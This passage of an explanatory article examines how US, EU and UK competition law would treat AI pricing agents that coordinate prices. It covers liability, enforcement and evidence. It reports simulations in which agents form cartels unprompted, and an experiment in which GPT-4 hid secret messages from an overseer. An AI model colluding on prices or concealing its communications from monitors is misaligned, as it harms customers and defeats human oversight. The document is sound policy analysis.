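In the United States, competition law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. In *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, a podcast by the law firm Goodwin, the lawyer Arman Oruc illustrates this rule with petrol stations. A station may copy the $5.50 a gallon it sees across the street. But its owner breaks the law by calling the competitor to ask whether it will stick to $5.50 and promising to do the same.

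Customers pay $5.50 either way. But a court can order the owners to stop making promises to each other, while it can't sensibly order one of them to ignore a price posted on a sign. It also can't easily tell whether a price is high because the owners fear a price war or because their costs are higher.

European law covers a little more conduct. Linsey McCallum, a competition official at the European Commission, told a conference that enforcers do not have to prove an agreement. According to MLex, it is enough to show that competitors exchanged sensitive information or engaged in "concerted" practices, a looser kind of coordination. This may not cover two sellers that only watch each other's public prices.

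The UK's ordinary prohibition on collusion also requires an agreement or a concerted practice, but the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) points out that the authority can open a market investigation and remedy harmful coordination without proving any common understanding. Market investigations are the clearest legal tool for tacit collusion between agents, though they cover a whole market and are better suited to changing how it works than to punishing a seller.

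The two caterers might arrive at $24 in four ways:

| What happens | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on $24 and have their agents keep to it | Illegal in all three jurisdictions |
| Both owners give confidential prices to one pricing service, each knowing that the other does so | Probably illegal, though in the United States much depends on proving an understanding between the owners |
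| The agents agree on $24 by message, and neither owner knows | The messages are strong evidence of coordination, but a person's intent is hard to prove |
| The agents never communicate, and each keeps its price at $24 | Hard to reach, except through a UK market investigation |

The CMA dealt with a case of the first kind in 2016, when two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and carried out the agreement with pricing software that did not use a language model.

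### Who would be liable

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions shaped by their AI systems. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that under the CMA's consumer guidance a business can't shift the blame to the company that supplied the agent. The firm expects competition authorities across Europe to take a similar line.

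Criminal liability is less clear. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad set out how the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcers were thinking about conspirators who send an agent to coordinate with competitors, or with the competitors' own agents. He said that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, whoever or whatever carried out the plan. The government also doesn't have to prove that those people knew the plan was a crime.

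That covers an owner who uses an agent to collude with competitors instead of phoning them. It does not settle the case the simulations suggest, in which the owner asks only for profit and the agent comes up with the cartel on its own. Glad said he was not announcing a legal theory. An owner who later reads the agent's messages and keeps charging $24 would be in a much worse position than one who never saw them, so owners unfortunately have a reason not to read the messages.

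Software suppliers can be liable as well. The CMA warns that a pricing consultant may break the law by advising competitors on the basis of each other's confidential information. Glad raised a similar possibility for language models, since many AI providers train on users' inputs unless the users opt out. If competing firms entered their confidential prices into the same model, each knowing that the others did, they could conspire through it.

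Using the same model is not enough by itself to show collusion. Mayer Brown reads two recent American appeal rulings as depending on whether the software pools competitors' private information. In one, on 29 July 2026, the court revived a claim that casino hotels had conspired by giving confidential pricing data to shared software. In May, Glad had cited a lower court's dismissal of the claim. The appeals court found the claim plausible enough to proceed but did not decide whether the hotels colluded.

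The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is one example of a remedy. RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report prices for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms do not ban pricing algorithms, but they make it harder for landlords to coordinate through the software. They would not stop two agents from coordinating by reading each other's public prices.

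### What the authorities are doing about agents

Most public enforcement has involved shared software that people chose to use. The CMA opened an investigation in February 2026 into whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. Paul Weiss' *Enforcement on algorithmic pricing starts to bite in Europe* reports that the European Commission has several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. In the public cases, authorities do not allege that language-model agents formed a cartel on their own.

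Officials are nevertheless preparing for it. In September 2025 the Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, said the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative required "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion by France's Autorité de la concurrence, links the risk to agents taking part in price negotiations. It notes that shopping through agents had not yet reached France, and recommends using existing law before writing new rules. This seems sensible while most sellers still post their prices.

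The authorities may be too confident about finding evidence. Glad argued that software creates more of it, because every automated bid and every query to a model leaves a record. He also expected more potential informants, since engineers, data scientists and sales staff may all know how a pricing tool works. In January 2026 his division paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, and the CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about a cartel.

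If two agents agree on a price, there may be no insider to report it, and their messages can help investigators only if someone has kept them. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* summarises an argument that private bargaining between agents may leave no trace that enforcers can use. Payment records won't supply the missing evidence, because even AP2's mandates leave out the conversation that led to a deal.

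Agents may also be able to hide what they are saying. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 managed 26% of the time to pass a secret message inside innocent-looking text without an equally capable overseer noticing. The researchers had told it to hide the message, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

The CMA offers businesses more practical advice. It suggests testing a pricing model with differently worded instructions and telling it explicitly not to collude. The first suggestion fits Fish and colleagues' finding that a small change in wording can raise prices. The second takes so little effort that a business has little excuse for skipping it, although nobody has yet shown how well it works against tacit collusion. Market operators could help by keeping agents' messages for a fixed period and giving investigators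 access under a court order, much as they already keep records of orders and payments.
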